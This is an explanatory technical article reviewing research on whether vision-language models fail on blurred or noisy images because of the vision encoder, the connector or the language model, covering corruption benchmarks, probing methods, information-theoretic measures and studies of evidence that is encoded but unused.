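# Whether multimodal models fail on degraded images because of the vision encoder or the language model

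## How a degraded image reaches the answer

A multimodal model takes images and text as input and answers in text. Researchers also call it a vision-language model (VLM) or multimodal large language model (MLLM). People use these models to read invoices, describe photographs and interpret charts, and engineers have started to build them into driving systems and tools for medical diagnosis. Most have a vision encoder, a network that turns an image into lists of numbers, and a large language model, which produces the text. A few layers called the connector link the two.

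Everyday photographs are often degraded by shaky hands, misted lenses or file compression. Degradation here means ordinary damage to the pixels like this, and excludes adversarial perturbations, which an attacker computes to fool a particular network. Multimodal models make more mistakes on degraded images, and researchers disagree about which part of the model is responsible.

### From photograph to answer

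Suppose someone takes a blurred photo of two cyclists from a moving car and asks LLaVA-1.5 how many cyclists there are. LLaVA-1.5 is an open model from 2023 that researchers still test because its design is simple. In *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) built it by joining an existing vision encoder (CLIP) to an existing language model (Vicuna) with a small connector.

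Motion blur removes detail from the photograph before any network runs. It turns each pixel into an average of the pixels along the line of movement, which flattens fine edges, perhaps including the gap between two overlapping riders. Software then scales the photograph to 336 × 336 pixels and cuts it into a 24 × 24 grid of 576 square patches. Each patch is 14 pixels on a side and consists of 14 × 14 × 3 = 588 colour values.

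CLIP converts every patch into a vector (a list of numbers), adds a code for the patch's position, and passes all the vectors through 24 layers. In each layer, self-attention lets every vector take in information from the others. In the cyclist image, the vector for a smeared patch can pick up context from clearer surroundings, but the damage can also spread to the vectors for other patches. By the last layer, every vector contains information from patches other than its own.

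The encoder's training also affects what it keeps from an image. OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million pairs of images and texts, moving each image's vector towards the vector for its own text and away from the vectors for other texts. Xiao's *Vision Encoders in Vision-Language Models* points out that this objective rewards capturing an image's overall meaning more than its fine spatial detail. A caption like "cyclists on a road" fits two riders as well as three, so the training puts little pressure on the encoder to preserve the count, even in a sharp picture.

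The encoder outputs 576 vectors of 1,024 numbers each, which the connector converts into a form the language model can use. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) describes the original LLaVA's connector as a single trained matrix W that turns the image features Z into language-model inputs H, with H = WZ. LLaVA-1.5 uses two layers with a nonlinear function between them. Both connectors process each vector separately, so neither can fill a gap in one patch with evidence from its neighbours. The resulting 576 vectors, called image tokens, are the same length as the vectors that represent words. That length is 5,120 in the configuration that *X-LLaVA* (2024) describes, and shorter in the 7-billion-parameter model followed here.

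Vicuna then receives the image tokens and the words of the question as one sequence. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes the same step in a later model, Qwen2.5-VL, where the patch vectors enter the context just as word vectors do. The 7-billion-parameter Vicuna has 32 layers, according to *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026). In these layers, attention carries information from the image tokens to the positions of the question and then to the last position, where the model computes a probability for every entry in its vocabulary. The model adds one entry to the answer and repeats the process until the answer is complete. The answer might be "two" for a sharp photograph and "one" for the blurred version.

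The last step always produces an answer. Even if the image tokens carried no information about cyclists, the wording of the question and the patterns learned in training would still make some numbers more probable than others. Researchers call these default probabilities the language prior.

Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL, which appears in much of the newer research, has no fixed input size, according to the *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025). The model rounds an image's height and width to multiples of 28 pixels and cuts the image into 14-pixel patches, which a 32-layer encoder processes. The connector then joins each 2 × 2 block of neighbouring patch vectors into one image token, so an image of 896 × 896 pixels gives 4,096 patches and 1,024 image tokens. Four of the encoder layers apply attention across the whole image, and the rest limit it to windows of at most 8 × 8 patches. The language model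 has 28 layers in the 7-billion-parameter version and 36 in the 3-billion-parameter version.

The training differs too. The original LLaVA kept its CLIP encoder frozen, meaning that the encoder's weights stayed fixed while the other parts adapted to its output. Alibaba's team trained Qwen's encoder from scratch and later trained the encoder, connector and language model together, so each part has adapted to the others. The encoder and language model are even less separate in its successor. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes features from several encoder layers going directly into several layers of the language model. A few recent models, including Gemma 4 12B, have no vision encoder.

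### Families of degradation and levels of severity

Most experiments take their list of degradations from Hendrycks and Dietterich's *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019). They wrote algorithms for 15 kinds of damage and applied them to photographs from ImageNet, a standard object-recognition dataset. In the resulting dataset, ImageNet-C, the damage falls into four families.

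| Family | Degradations | Everyday causes |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | Low light, the discrete nature of light, bit errors |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Poor focus, a textured window, a fast-moving camera, a camera rushing towards an object |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Precipitation, ice on the lens, mist, changing daylight |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG | Lighting, stretching of small regions, enlargement of a small image, lossy compression |

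Each kind of damage comes in five levels of severity, which makes 75 damaged versions of every photograph. Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted to measure average performance on damage that is common in photographs, whereas research on adversarial attacks measures worst-case performance.

A severity level measures how strongly an algorithm alters an image, but it is a poor predictor of how much a model's performance will drop. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 models on 49 kinds of alteration in 133 settings. On MMBench, a multiple-choice test of perception and reasoning, strong darkening lowered scores by 1.6 percentage points on average, while mild glass blur, which looks far less drastic to a person, lowered them by 8.1. Resampling and geometric distortion caused the largest losses, up to 34 points.

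At the top of the severity scale, the damage may remove the object from the picture altogether. *SwordBench* (2026) leaves out severity 5 of ImageNet-C for this reason. In *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models Against Image Corruptions*, Qiu, Kan and colleagues (2025) try to avoid the problem by capping damage that has no natural maximum at the greatest strength at which people can still recognise the image. If the pixels no longer show two cyclists, no encoder could have detected them, and the wrong answer is not evidence against either the encoder or the language model.

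Some researchers therefore adjust the severity of the degradation to the model they are testing. *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (2026) starts with images that a given model recognises, degrades each one step by step, and keeps the first version on which that model fails. Bhutani, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Predicting Image-Token Repair Boundaries in Vision-Language Models*, look for the lowest severity that reduces a model's accuracy by at least 15 points, so that they can compare types of degradation that reduce accuracy by similar amounts.

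Nearly all of this damage is synthetic, because an experimenter who computes the blur also has the sharp original for comparison. How well it represents real damage is less certain. Qiu and colleagues tested this on 4,913 sharp photographs that had real blurred counterparts, using the Fréchet inception distance, which measures how far apart two sets of images lie in the features of a neural network. The distance from the real blurred photographs was 15.9 for the synthetically blurred ones and 22.9 for the sharp ones. Qiu and colleagues call the synthetic blur a faithful approximation, which seems generous, because it is closer to real blur than a sharp photograph is but much of the distance remains.

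### What degradation costs

*On the Limits of Representation-Based Test-Time Adaptation for Multimodal LLMs* (Piórczyński, Masarczyk and colleagues, 2026) measured the loss on three small open models using RealWorldQA, a set of 765 multiple-choice questions about real-world scenes. It applied the 15 degradations of ImageNet-C at severity 5 and averaged the results.

| Model | Accuracy on clean images | Mean accuracy on degraded images | Loss in points |
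|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-2B | 62.5% | 54.4% | 8.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 65.6% | 53.3% | 12.3 |
| Ovis2-4B | 69.4% | 59.0% | 10.4 |

On average, Qwen2.5-VL-3B answered about 94 fewer of the 765 questions correctly when the images were degraded. It scored three points higher than InternVL3-2B on clean images but one point lower on degraded ones, so clean-image accuracy would have been a misleading guide to which model handles degradation better. The losses also varied widely by type of degradation. Brightness changes lowered the three models' accuracy by 0.9 to 4.0 points, while contrast changes and Gaussian noise lowered Qwen2.5-VL-3B's by 15.5 and 14.8 points.

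These models have between 2 and 4 billion parameters, and their language models all come from the Qwen2.5 family. Larger systems lose accuracy too. On a reduced set of questions from the benchmark by Qiu and colleagues, with 40 kinds of damage, GPT-4o fell from 70.5 to 62.2 and Gemini 2.0 Flash from 79.7 to 73.2. LLaVA-1.5, a much weaker system overall, fell only from 66.6 to 62.7, about level with GPT-4o. The performance of GPT-5.2, a newer closed model, also depends on what information the damage removes. *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (2026) reports that it scored 88.9 on scientific figures when the blurred content could be recovered from the surrounding context, and 81.7 when it could not.

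### Looking inside the model

Accuracy measures only whether the final answer is correct. To find the stage at which an answer went wrong, researchers examine the vectors inside the model, mostly with the following methods.

A linear probe is a small classifier trained on a network's internal vectors. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced the idea. For example, researchers could train a probe on encoder vectors from many street photographs to tell one cyclist from two, then test it on new photographs. If it succeeds, the vectors contain the distinction in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

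The logit lens takes a vector from a middle layer of the language model and converts it into word probabilities. It uses the same final step that the model applies to its last layer's output, so it needs no new classifier. The probabilities show which words would be most likely if the model's computation stopped at that middle layer.

In activation patching, researchers run the model on the sharp photograph and store its internal vectors, then run it on the blurred version and overwrite chosen vectors with the stored ones. If the answer changes from "one" back to "two", replacing those vectors was enough to correct the error.

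Probes and the logit lens show what information an observer can extract from a vector, but an intervention such as patching is needed to determine whether the model's answer depends on that information.

### Why the location of the fault matters

Where the failure occurs determines what a developer should fix. Suppose the blurred pixels still show two cyclists but the encoder's vectors no longer distinguish two from one. The language model then can't tell from the vectors how many cyclists there are, so it makes sense to use a better encoder, perhaps one trained on blurred photographs. If the vectors do carry the distinction and the model still answers "one", a new encoder may not help. The developer would instead need to change how the parts are trained together, so that the language model learns to use what it receives. *A failure of Imagination* proposes self-distillation, which trains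 a model using its own outputs as targets, for a related failure to use visual features.

Researchers disagree about which case is typical. Qiu, Kan and colleagues (2026) note in *Revisiting Visual Corruptions in LVLMs* that earlier work mostly blamed weak use of the image and reliance on language priors, while Piórczyński and colleagues trace the damage to the encoder.

If the image itself no longer shows the second cyclist, neither repair will recover that detail. The useful response is then to say that the picture is too blurred to tell, which requires the model's confidence to fall when its accuracy does. Confidence is currently an unreliable signal. Piórczyński and colleagues measured how well the confidence of Qwen2.5-VL-3B separates its right answers from its wrong ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. It scored 0.684 on clean images and 0.588 under Gaussian noise.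 *The Illusion of Grounding* (2026) tested four models with blurred images and misleading documents, and found average gaps between stated confidence and actual accuracy of 16 to 30 percentage points.

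## What it means for a failure to originate in one component

A wrong count of the two cyclists can originate in four places. The pixels may no longer show a second rider, the encoder may drop evidence that the pixels still hold, the connector may lose that evidence while converting the encoder's output into image tokens, or the language model may receive the evidence and still answer "one".

*Lost in Embeddings* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) represents a multimodal model as nested functions. This suggests locating a failure by checking each function's output in order and stopping at the first one that lacks the evidence. But a person or program has to inspect each output, and one may miss evidence that another would find.

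### Checking the stages one by one

Testing human readers can show whether an image's pixels contain the evidence needed to answer a question. *Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (2026) used 300 images that each contain two layers of text, one drawn in contours and one in shading, and asked ten participants to type what they could read. At 512 × 512 pixels, they read both layers correctly in 96.0% of the images. If a multimodal model reports only one layer at that size, missing evidence in the pixels probably does not explain the failure. At 64 × 64 pixels, the participants read none of the contour text but 98.7% of the shading text, so whether a small image still contains the evidence depends on which text the question is about.

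However, an image that people cannot read may still contain the answer. In *Forensic Reconstruction of Severely Degraded License Plates*, Lorch, Agarwal and Farid (2019) trained a network to read noisy number plates at very low resolution. On plates 25 pixels wide, at one of the middle noise levels, it identified 72.9% of the characters, compared with 33.3% for people on a similar task.

A failure may originate in the encoder if a different network can extract more information from the same image. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) compared the original SigLIP, a widely used vision encoder, with the version inside the multimodal model LLaVA-OneVision, whose training had altered the encoder. The original did better on all six probing tasks. But the vectors from the altered version had already passed through the connector, so the comparison doesn't show whether the encoder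 or the connector lost the information.

Connectors are hard to judge. Li and colleagues used photographs of 200 bird species to check how often an image's nearest neighbour, measured by the distance between vectors, showed the same species before and after the connector. They also recorded how many of an image's 100 nearest neighbours stayed the same after the connector.

| Model | Neighbours kept after the connector | Correct nearest neighbour, before | Correct nearest neighbour, after |
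|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 40% | 8.3% | 6.2% |
| Idefics2 | 39% | 13.1% | 10.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 8% | 4.2% | 10.7% |

Qwen2.5-VL's connector preserves far fewer neighbours than those of the other two models, yet it is the only one that makes the species easier to find. A large change in the vectors is therefore weak evidence that useful information has been lost. Li and colleagues suspect that Qwen2.5-VL's result comes from training its encoder together with the rest of the model.

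### The data processing inequality

Information theory seems to remove the need to choose a reader, because it measures the most that any reader could extract. Let S be the fact in question (one cyclist or two), P the pixels, F the encoder's features, T the image tokens and A the answer. The mutual information I(S; P) is the number of bits by which the pixels reduce uncertainty about S. If one and two cyclists are equally likely and a sharp photograph always shows which is true, I(S; P) is one bit.

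Each stage works only from the output of the stage before, which makes the sequence a Markov chain. The data processing inequality then gives

I(S; P) ≥ I(S; F) ≥ I(S; T) ≥ I(S; A)

for a fixed question. (In Qwen3-VL, where several encoder layers feed the language model directly, F has to include all of them.) No later computation can bring back information about the source that an earlier step lost, as *Quantum information theory* explains. So if the blurred pixels are equally compatible with one rider and two, every term is zero.

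Once the pixels hold some evidence, the inequality is of little further use. It sets an upper limit for each stage but doesn't determine how far below that limit the stage falls. The limit may also barely drop from one stage to the next, because a function that gives every input a different output preserves all the mutual information, as *Conditional probing* (2021) points out for representations in general. The encoder in LLaVA-1.5 receives 338,688 colour values and outputs 589,824 numbers, which is enough to give almost any two photographs different outputs, even if they differ only in the last decimal places. An encoder with random weights might do the same. By this measure such an encoder has no faults, and every error on a legible image counts as the language model's.

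The inequality also implies that an encoder contributes nothing, since the pixels already contain at least as much information as the features. Ge, Li and Qiu (2026) come close to testing this directly in *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* They trained two versions of a 323-million-parameter language model. One received pixel patches through a single linear layer, and the other received the output of a frozen SigLIP 2 encoder. To measure how much each version relied on the arrangement of the image, they shuffled the patches and recorded how much worse it predicted the accompanying text. On images of documents, shuffling raised the loss by 0.70 nats per text token with the encoder and by 0.06 without it (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The image raised accuracy on digits in answers about documents from 62% to 90% with the encoder, but by only 2 to 3 points without it.

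The small model without an encoder had the richer input but extracted almost no information from it. The pixels weren't the limit, because Ge and colleagues got 0.53 to 0.76 nats from the same measurement on the same documents with much larger encoder-free models, including Gemma 4 12B.

### Usable information

The small model lacked information it could use. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines usable information relative to a reader. Its example is an intercepted, encrypted message. In Shannon's sense, the message contains as much information about the sender's plans as the plain text does, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it, but anyone else learns almost nothing from it.

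Let V be the set of prediction rules open to a reader, for instance all linear classifiers. For each rule, take the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the rule gives to the true value of S. H_V(S | F) is the lowest average that any rule in V achieves when it receives F, and H_V(S) is the lowest without F. Usable information is the difference:

I_V(F → S) = H_V(S) − H_V(S | F)

Xu and colleagues require that the reader always be able to ignore F, so the quantity can't be negative. The quantity equals the mutual information if V contains every possible function.

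Mutual information and usable information can differ widely, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose the features contain two independent numbers, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the photograph shows two cyclists exactly when the numbers differ. The two numbers together determine whether there are two cyclists, so the mutual information is one bit. A linear classifier uses a weighted sum of the numbers, and no weighted sum separates (0, 1) and (1, 0) from (0, 0) and (1, 1). Its best prediction is a probability of one half for each answer, so the usable information is zero bits. Adding a layer that computes whether the numbers differ leaves the mutual information at one bit but raises the usable information for a linear classifier from zero bits to one.

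*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes the general pattern that a highly nonlinear encoding can be rich in total information but poor in usable information. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) proves that the data processing inequality also fails for a reader whose beliefs come from a limited set of examples, so the reader's experience matters as well as its form. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea with a measure of how much structure a learner with limited computing power can extract from data.

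Usable evidence can be missing at one stage and present at a later one, which undermines the procedure of stopping at the first stage that lacks it. This happens in practice. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* reports that the language model refines the visual information it receives, although on three of the six tasks it still falls short of the original SigLIP.

Usable information is an average over many images, but blame usually concerns one answer. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) gives a version for single examples, which can be negative. If a reader gives "two" a probability of 0.5 with no photograph and 0.2 after seeing the blurred one, the photograph contributed log₂(0.2 / 0.5), or about −1.3 bits. So blur can mislead a reader as well as deprive it of evidence, and the usual labels for errors don't cover cases where it misleads.

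### Representation failures and utilisation failures

The most explicit definitions come from Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*. Take a question that the model answers wrongly. If the model's internal representations contain enough signal to support the correct answer, the error is a utilisation failure. If they do not, it is a representation failure. Let φ equal 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. Nobody can observe φ, even with full access to the vectors. The quantity of interest is the share of errors in which sufficient evidence was encoded:

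μ = P(φ = 1 | error)

Representation failures make up the remaining 1 − μ.

Veikherman and colleagues use a probe to look for the evidence in the image tokens as they pass through the language model's layers. The image tokens come before the question, and each token can draw only on earlier ones, so the question can't influence what the probe finds. For a question such as "What is the colour of the car?", the evidence counts as present only if the probe detects both the car and its colour. Counting cyclists would require extending the probe to distinguish separate riders and avoid counting any of them twice. Questions that also need outside knowledge, such as which company made the car, make the definition less clear, because a wrong answer may be due to the model not knowing a fact.

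A representation failure in this sense covers three of the four origins, because the evidence may have been lost in the pixels, the encoder or the connector. Veikherman and colleagues write that such failures call for a better encoder, but a better encoder would help with a badly blurred photograph only if the pixels still contained the answer.

Zhang (2026), in *Encoded but Disconnected*, draws the line elsewhere, applying the logit lens at the last text position, where the answer is about to appear, rather than at the image tokens. If the evidence is in the image tokens but never reaches that position, Veikherman's probe would detect it, and the failure would count as one of utilisation. Zhang's method would find no trace of the correct answer, so the same failure could be classified as one of perception. Zhang also has a third label, prior override, for any wrong answer that matches the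 model's habitual "yes" or "no", regardless of what the middle layers held.

*Failing to See or Failing to Know?* labels failures by the model's behaviour. The researchers ask the model whether the image shows a given entity, then repeat the question with three false names. The model passes only if it gets all four right. If it passes on the clean image but fails on the degraded one, they record a visual-evidence failure. Since the test runs the entire model, this label doesn't show whether the encoder or the language model failed. The researchers warn against treating their labels as causal ground truth, or as proof that each error has a single source.

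Evidence that counts as "encoded" may have little effect on the output. When Zhang replaced the vectors in the layers where the correct answer was readable, almost none of the final answers changed.

### Bounds for an imperfect probe

A probe can err in both directions. It may report evidence that is absent, because it has learned to rely on some correlated cue, or it may miss evidence that is there. Veikherman and colleagues therefore calculate limits for μ from two edited versions of each image, one that makes the relevant evidence more salient and one that makes it less so. Their argument has four premises:

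1. Neither edit changes the correct answer.
2. Among errors where the evidence was encoded, the probe detects it in the original image at least as often as it detects evidence across all errors after the strengthening edit.
3. Among errors where the evidence was absent, the probe finds nothing in the original image at least as often as it finds nothing across all errors after the weakening edit.
4. The probe detects evidence in at least some strengthened images and misses it in at least some weakened ones, so that the fractions below exist.

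The argument depends mainly on the second and third premises. The justification is that φ directly describes what the probe tests for, while an edit changes it only indirectly and perhaps imperfectly.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 errors, the probe detects evidence in 700 of the original images. It detects evidence in 900 after the strengthening edit and in 200 after the weakening edit.

For the lower bound, let N be the number of errors in which the evidence was truly absent. By the third premise, the probe finds nothing in at least 80% of them, and all of those belong to the 300. So 0.8 × N is at most 300, which means N is at most 375. The other errors, at least 625 of the 1,000 (62.5%), must be utilisation failures.

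For the upper bound, let K be the number of errors in which the evidence was encoded. By the second premise the probe detects at least 90% of these, and they all belong to the 700. So 0.9 × K is at most 700, which puts K at no more than 777, or 77.8% as a proportion before rounding down to whole errors. In general,

1 − (misses on originals / misses on weakened images) ≤ μ ≤ detections on originals / detections on strengthened images

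and in the example 1 − 0.30 / 0.80 = 0.625 and 0.70 / 0.90 = 0.778.

The raw detection rate, here 70%, always falls between the bounds, because neither denominator can exceed the full set of errors. If both main premises held with exact equality, the probe would detect 90% of encoded evidence and wrongly report evidence in 20% of the cases without it. Solving 0.7 = 0.9μ + 0.2(1 − μ) then gives μ = 71.4%. The premises are in effect claims about the probe's accuracy, which nobody can measure directly, so the edited images serve as a proxy. Veikherman and colleagues use bounds of this kind to attribute most of two models' errors on clean photographs to utilisation.

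### When the image is already degraded

These bounds were designed for clear photographs. Veikherman and colleagues name blurring the object as one possible weakening edit, but in their experiment they mixed noise into the object's pixels at a strength of 30%. They chose that strength because the object stayed identifiable, whereas at 90% the correct answer was no longer recoverable. Blur and noise are the degradations whose effects researchers want to explain, so on an already degraded image the weakening edit adds more of the same damage.

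That casts doubt on the third premise. Suppose the first blur has removed the colour of a traffic light from the features but left the outline of the junction and the queue of waiting cars. A probe may still predict "red" from the cars, which would wrongly suggest that the features contain the light's colour. If a second blur removes the cars as well, the probe no longer detects the colour. It therefore misses more often on the weakened images than on the originals that lacked the evidence, which is the opposite of what the premise requires.

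In the invented example, this can put the lower bound above the true share. Suppose there are still 700 detections, but 500 of the 1,000 errors lack the evidence. If the probe finds nothing in half of those 500 and in 10% of the 500 where the evidence is encoded, it finds nothing in 250 + 50 = 300 errors, as before. The formula still returns a lower bound of 62.5%, although the evidence is encoded in only 50% of the errors.

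The upper bound may be too loose to be useful on photographs that are blurred throughout. Veikherman and colleagues strengthened the evidence by blurring everything except the object. This raised detection only slightly even on clear photographs, and it would probably have less effect on blurred ones. Researchers who added the blur themselves could use the sharp original as the strengthened version, but the second premise would then require the probe to detect faint evidence as reliably as clear evidence. Suppose the probe never reports evidence falsely, and detects it in 90% of sharp cases but only 70% of faint but sufficient ones. If it detected evidence in 70% of the errors, every error would be a utilisation failure, yet the bound would put the maximum at 77.8% (70/90).

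A more direct check would be to paint over the object and leave its surroundings blurred. If the probe still detected the object, the detection would have to come from the context, so the rate of these detections would estimate the probe's false detection rate at that level of blur.

### The same number plate under different readers

Even if a probe detected φ perfectly, φ would still depend on what counts as sufficient signal. For example, a multimodal model might misread a blurred photograph of a number plate that an expert can read. A linear probe trained on the encoder's features might fail to identify the characters, while a small transformer trained on the same features succeeds.

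| Reader | Input | Result | Where the verdict places the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | Pixels | Reads the plate | Somewhere after the pixels |
| Linear probe | Encoder features | Fails | The encoder |
| Small transformer | Encoder features | Succeeds | The connector or the language model |

Nothing about the photograph or the model changes from row to row.

How much a network can read from a degraded image depends on its training. Lorch and colleagues tested one network design on the same 1,000 photographs of real number plates after each of three rounds of training. For plates 25 pixels wide at the noise level mentioned above, it identified 39.8% of characters after training on plain synthetic plates and 55.1% after training on more realistic ones. Fine-tuning on photographs of real plates raised this to the 72.9% already quoted. Someone who had stopped after the first round could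 easily have concluded that most of the characters were unrecoverable.

Laroca, Nascimento and colleagues (2026), in *ICPR 2026 Competition on Low-Resolution License Plate Recognition*, gave 99 teams the same 3,000 plates, with five low-resolution images of each. The best system read 82.13% of the plates completely, the average was 61.3%, and six teams scored at or near zero. At least 82.13% of the plates were therefore readable, but it is unknown whether the rest were. Reading the plates also depended partly on knowing what to expect, since every plate followed one of two fixed patterns of letters and digits.

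Sharpening the image does not establish where a failure originates either. *LPLC* (2025) ran poor images of license plates through a super-resolution network, which produces a more detailed version of its input, and found characters in the output that were not in the originals. The winners of the competition still used super-resolution, but they trained it jointly with the network that reads the characters, so it learned to produce images that this particular network could use.

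We have to choose a reader, and neither extreme works. If the reader can be any function, almost no failure can be attributed to the encoder. If the only permitted reader is the multimodal model in its current form, every wrong answer counts as a lack of usable evidence, and utilisation failures cannot occur. As a middle course, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022), in *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, propose giving the probe the same architecture as the component that normally reads the vectors and training it from scratch. For image tokens, that would mean a transformer with access to all of them at once. A linear probe on single vectors is a weaker reader than the language model, so its failure is only weak evidence that the language model is not at fault.

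Pimentel and colleagues measured how much of a sentence's grammatical structure an attention head in a text model could recover. They estimated that an English sentence contains 31.2 bits of such information. A probe built like an attention head in BERT, an early language model, extracted up to 28.0 bits, while a more restricted probe of the kind used in earlier studies extracted only 23. But none of BERT's own heads, with the weights from its original training, produced attention patterns that closely resembled the grammatical structure. The first probe measured what a head of that design could extract, and BERT's heads may have used much less.

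## Evidence that is encoded but not used on clean images

Multimodal models make many mistakes on undamaged images, and blur or noise adds more. In an experiment by Veikherman and colleagues, LLaVA-1.6 wrongly answered 39.2% of questions about the colour, material or shape of an object in an ordinary photograph. Studies of this kind of error have found that the vision encoder's features often contain the evidence for the right answer, which suggests that the problem lies in the language model or the way the parts were trained together. Earlier research had blamed the encoder.

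### The case against the encoder

Tong, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Eyes Wide Shut?*, searched two large image collections for pairs that CLIP confuses. They kept pairs whose cosine similarity was above 0.95 for CLIP's vectors (1 means the vectors point in the same direction) but below 0.6 for vectors from DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without text. People can easily tell the images in such a pair apart, for instance because a dog faces left in one and right in the other.

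Tong and colleagues wrote 300 questions about 150 pairs of images and gave a model credit only if it answered both questions about a pair correctly, so guessing would score 25%. Every model tested except GPT-4V and Gemini scored below that, while people answered 95.7% of the individual questions correctly. The researchers then sorted the questions into nine kinds, such as orientation and counting. The kinds that were hard for CLIP tended to be hard for LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP too, with a correlation above 0.7. Larger CLIP-type encoders helped with only two of the nine kinds.

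Adding DINOv2 features to LLaVA improved its answers on these pairs. Mixing the two sets of features by weighted addition made the model worse at following instructions, but interleaving image tokens from both encoders avoided this.

The improvement is good evidence that CLIP's features lacked something, or at least held it in a form that was hard to use. The correlation is weaker evidence, because the team scored CLIP by having it match images with short descriptions. That task also uses CLIP's text encoder, which LLaVA doesn't contain and which can make a large difference to the score. In *Response Wide Shut?* (Chandhok, Fan and colleagues, 2025), CLIP matched 49.0% of synthetic scenes of one to four objects with the right description, but a linear probe on its image features gave the right count for 93.5%.

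A high cosine similarity doesn't prove that the evidence is missing either. Two unit vectors with a similarity of 0.95 are still about 0.32 apart, and a trained reader may be able to separate them.

### Probes that succeed where the models fail

*Vision language models are blind* (Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton et al., 2024) tested models on very simple drawings, with questions such as whether two circles overlap, how many times two lines cross, and which letter of a word has a red oval around it. Four leading commercial models of the time averaged 58% accuracy over seven tasks. Most models did better when the shapes or letters were further apart, so they had probably understood the questions.

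To test whether the encoders had captured the details, the team examined two small open models, Phi-3.5-vision and the 0.5-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-OneVision. They averaged each image's patch vectors and trained a linear probe on the result. Phi-3.5-vision answered 33.1% of the line questions correctly, no better than guessing, and 73.2% of the circle questions, while the probes on its encoder scored 99.5% and 99.8%. LLaVA-OneVision scored 37.8% and 83.6%, against 100% for the probes on both tasks. Probes on the connectors' output did equally well, so the connectors had not lost the information.

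Chandhok and colleagues found similar gaps on photographs when they tested seven models on recognising objects, counting them and describing their arrangement. For the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, the size of the gap depended on the task.

| Task | Guessing | Probe on the encoder | Probe after the connector | Written answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common objects | 6.6% | 96.8% | 95.8% | 90.2% |
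| Dog breeds | 6.6% | 91.9% | 88.7% | 19.9% |
| Bird species | 6.6% | 92.2% | 87.3% | 34.6% |
| Counting one to four objects | 25% | 93.0% | 94.0% | 81.0% |
| Left, right, above or below | 25% | 50.2% | 51.0% | 63.0% |

LLaVA-1.5's written answers name 19.9% of dog breeds correctly, 72 points below the encoder probe. Some of those correct answers may be guesses, because Vicuna, the model's language component, scored 11.6% on the same questions without any image. Chandhok and colleagues suspect that the language model had little opportunity to learn which features go with which name, because only 0.17% of LLaVA-1.5's fine-tuning examples concern dog breeds. A larger language model narrowed the gap but did not close it. The 34-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-NeXT, a successor to LLaVA-1.5, named 49.4% of the breeds, while the probe on its encoder identified 91.0%.

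The researchers also trained probes on the vectors that the language model produces as it answers. For LLaVA-1.5 and dog breeds, this probe reached only 25.9%, so the model's errors can't be explained only by a failure to put the breed into words. That explanation fits InstructBLIP better on bird species, where the same kind of probe reached 60.7% and the written answers 13.0%. "Encoded but unused" can therefore describe evidence that doesn't reach these vectors, or evidence that reaches them but doesn't determine the wording of the answer.

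### Reading the encoder directly

In *Hidden in plain sight*, Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) used no trained probes on five of their six tasks. For the sixth, depth estimation, they trained a small network on a separate dataset. In one of the five, the model sees a marked point in one photograph and must decide which of four points in a second photograph matches it. For this task, they computed the cosine similarity between the encoder's vector for the marked patch and its vector for each of the four candidates, and chose the candidate with the highest similarity.

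They compared these direct readouts with the answers of multimodal models built on the same encoders. They also repeated the questions with a blank image to get a blind baseline. With CLIP as the encoder, the scores were as follows:

| Task | Direct readout | Model's answers | Answers with a blank image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match a point across changes of light or viewpoint | 53.2% | 18.1% | 24.5% |
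| Match the same part on two objects | 38.4% | 29.7% | 29.8% |
| Match parts that have the same function | 29.5% | 17.1% | 14.9% |
| Choose the nearer object | 85.2% | 62.3% | 61.8% |
| Match an art style | 76.1% | 53.8% | 43.9% |
| Find the odd object out | 50.3% | 32.8% | 30.7% |

On most of these tasks, the model scored at most about two points higher with the real image than with a blank one. It also chose the answer letters in roughly the same proportions with and without the image, which suggests that the language prior determined many of its choices.

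Guessing would score 25% on each of the three matching tasks. On matching parts with the same function, CLIP's readout scored only slightly higher than that, and SigLIP's scored 24.8%, no better than chance. The model's failure on that task therefore gives little reason to blame the language model.

The design of the main experiment also favours a large gap. Fu and colleagues describe models in which only the connector was trained on images, while the encoder and language model stayed frozen. A language model that has never adapted to image tokens might use them badly. This could explain why DINOv2 had the best readout on five of the six tasks but never gave the best multimodal model, whereas Tong and colleagues, who followed LLaVA's training procedure, benefited from adding it. However, Fu and colleagues found the same kind of gap in Qwen-VL, Phi-3-Vision and InternVL, whose makers had trained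 the encoders for use in those systems. The exception was InternVL on tasks where its encoder's readout was poor, and the full model did no better on those tasks.

The evidence also remains inside the language model. When Fu and colleagues applied their readouts to the image tokens at successive layers, the scores mostly held up, although some fell sharply in the last layer. In a separate test, *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* found that for 33.3% of art-style questions, the language model contained the right visual information but did not use it in its answer.

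### Estimating the share of errors

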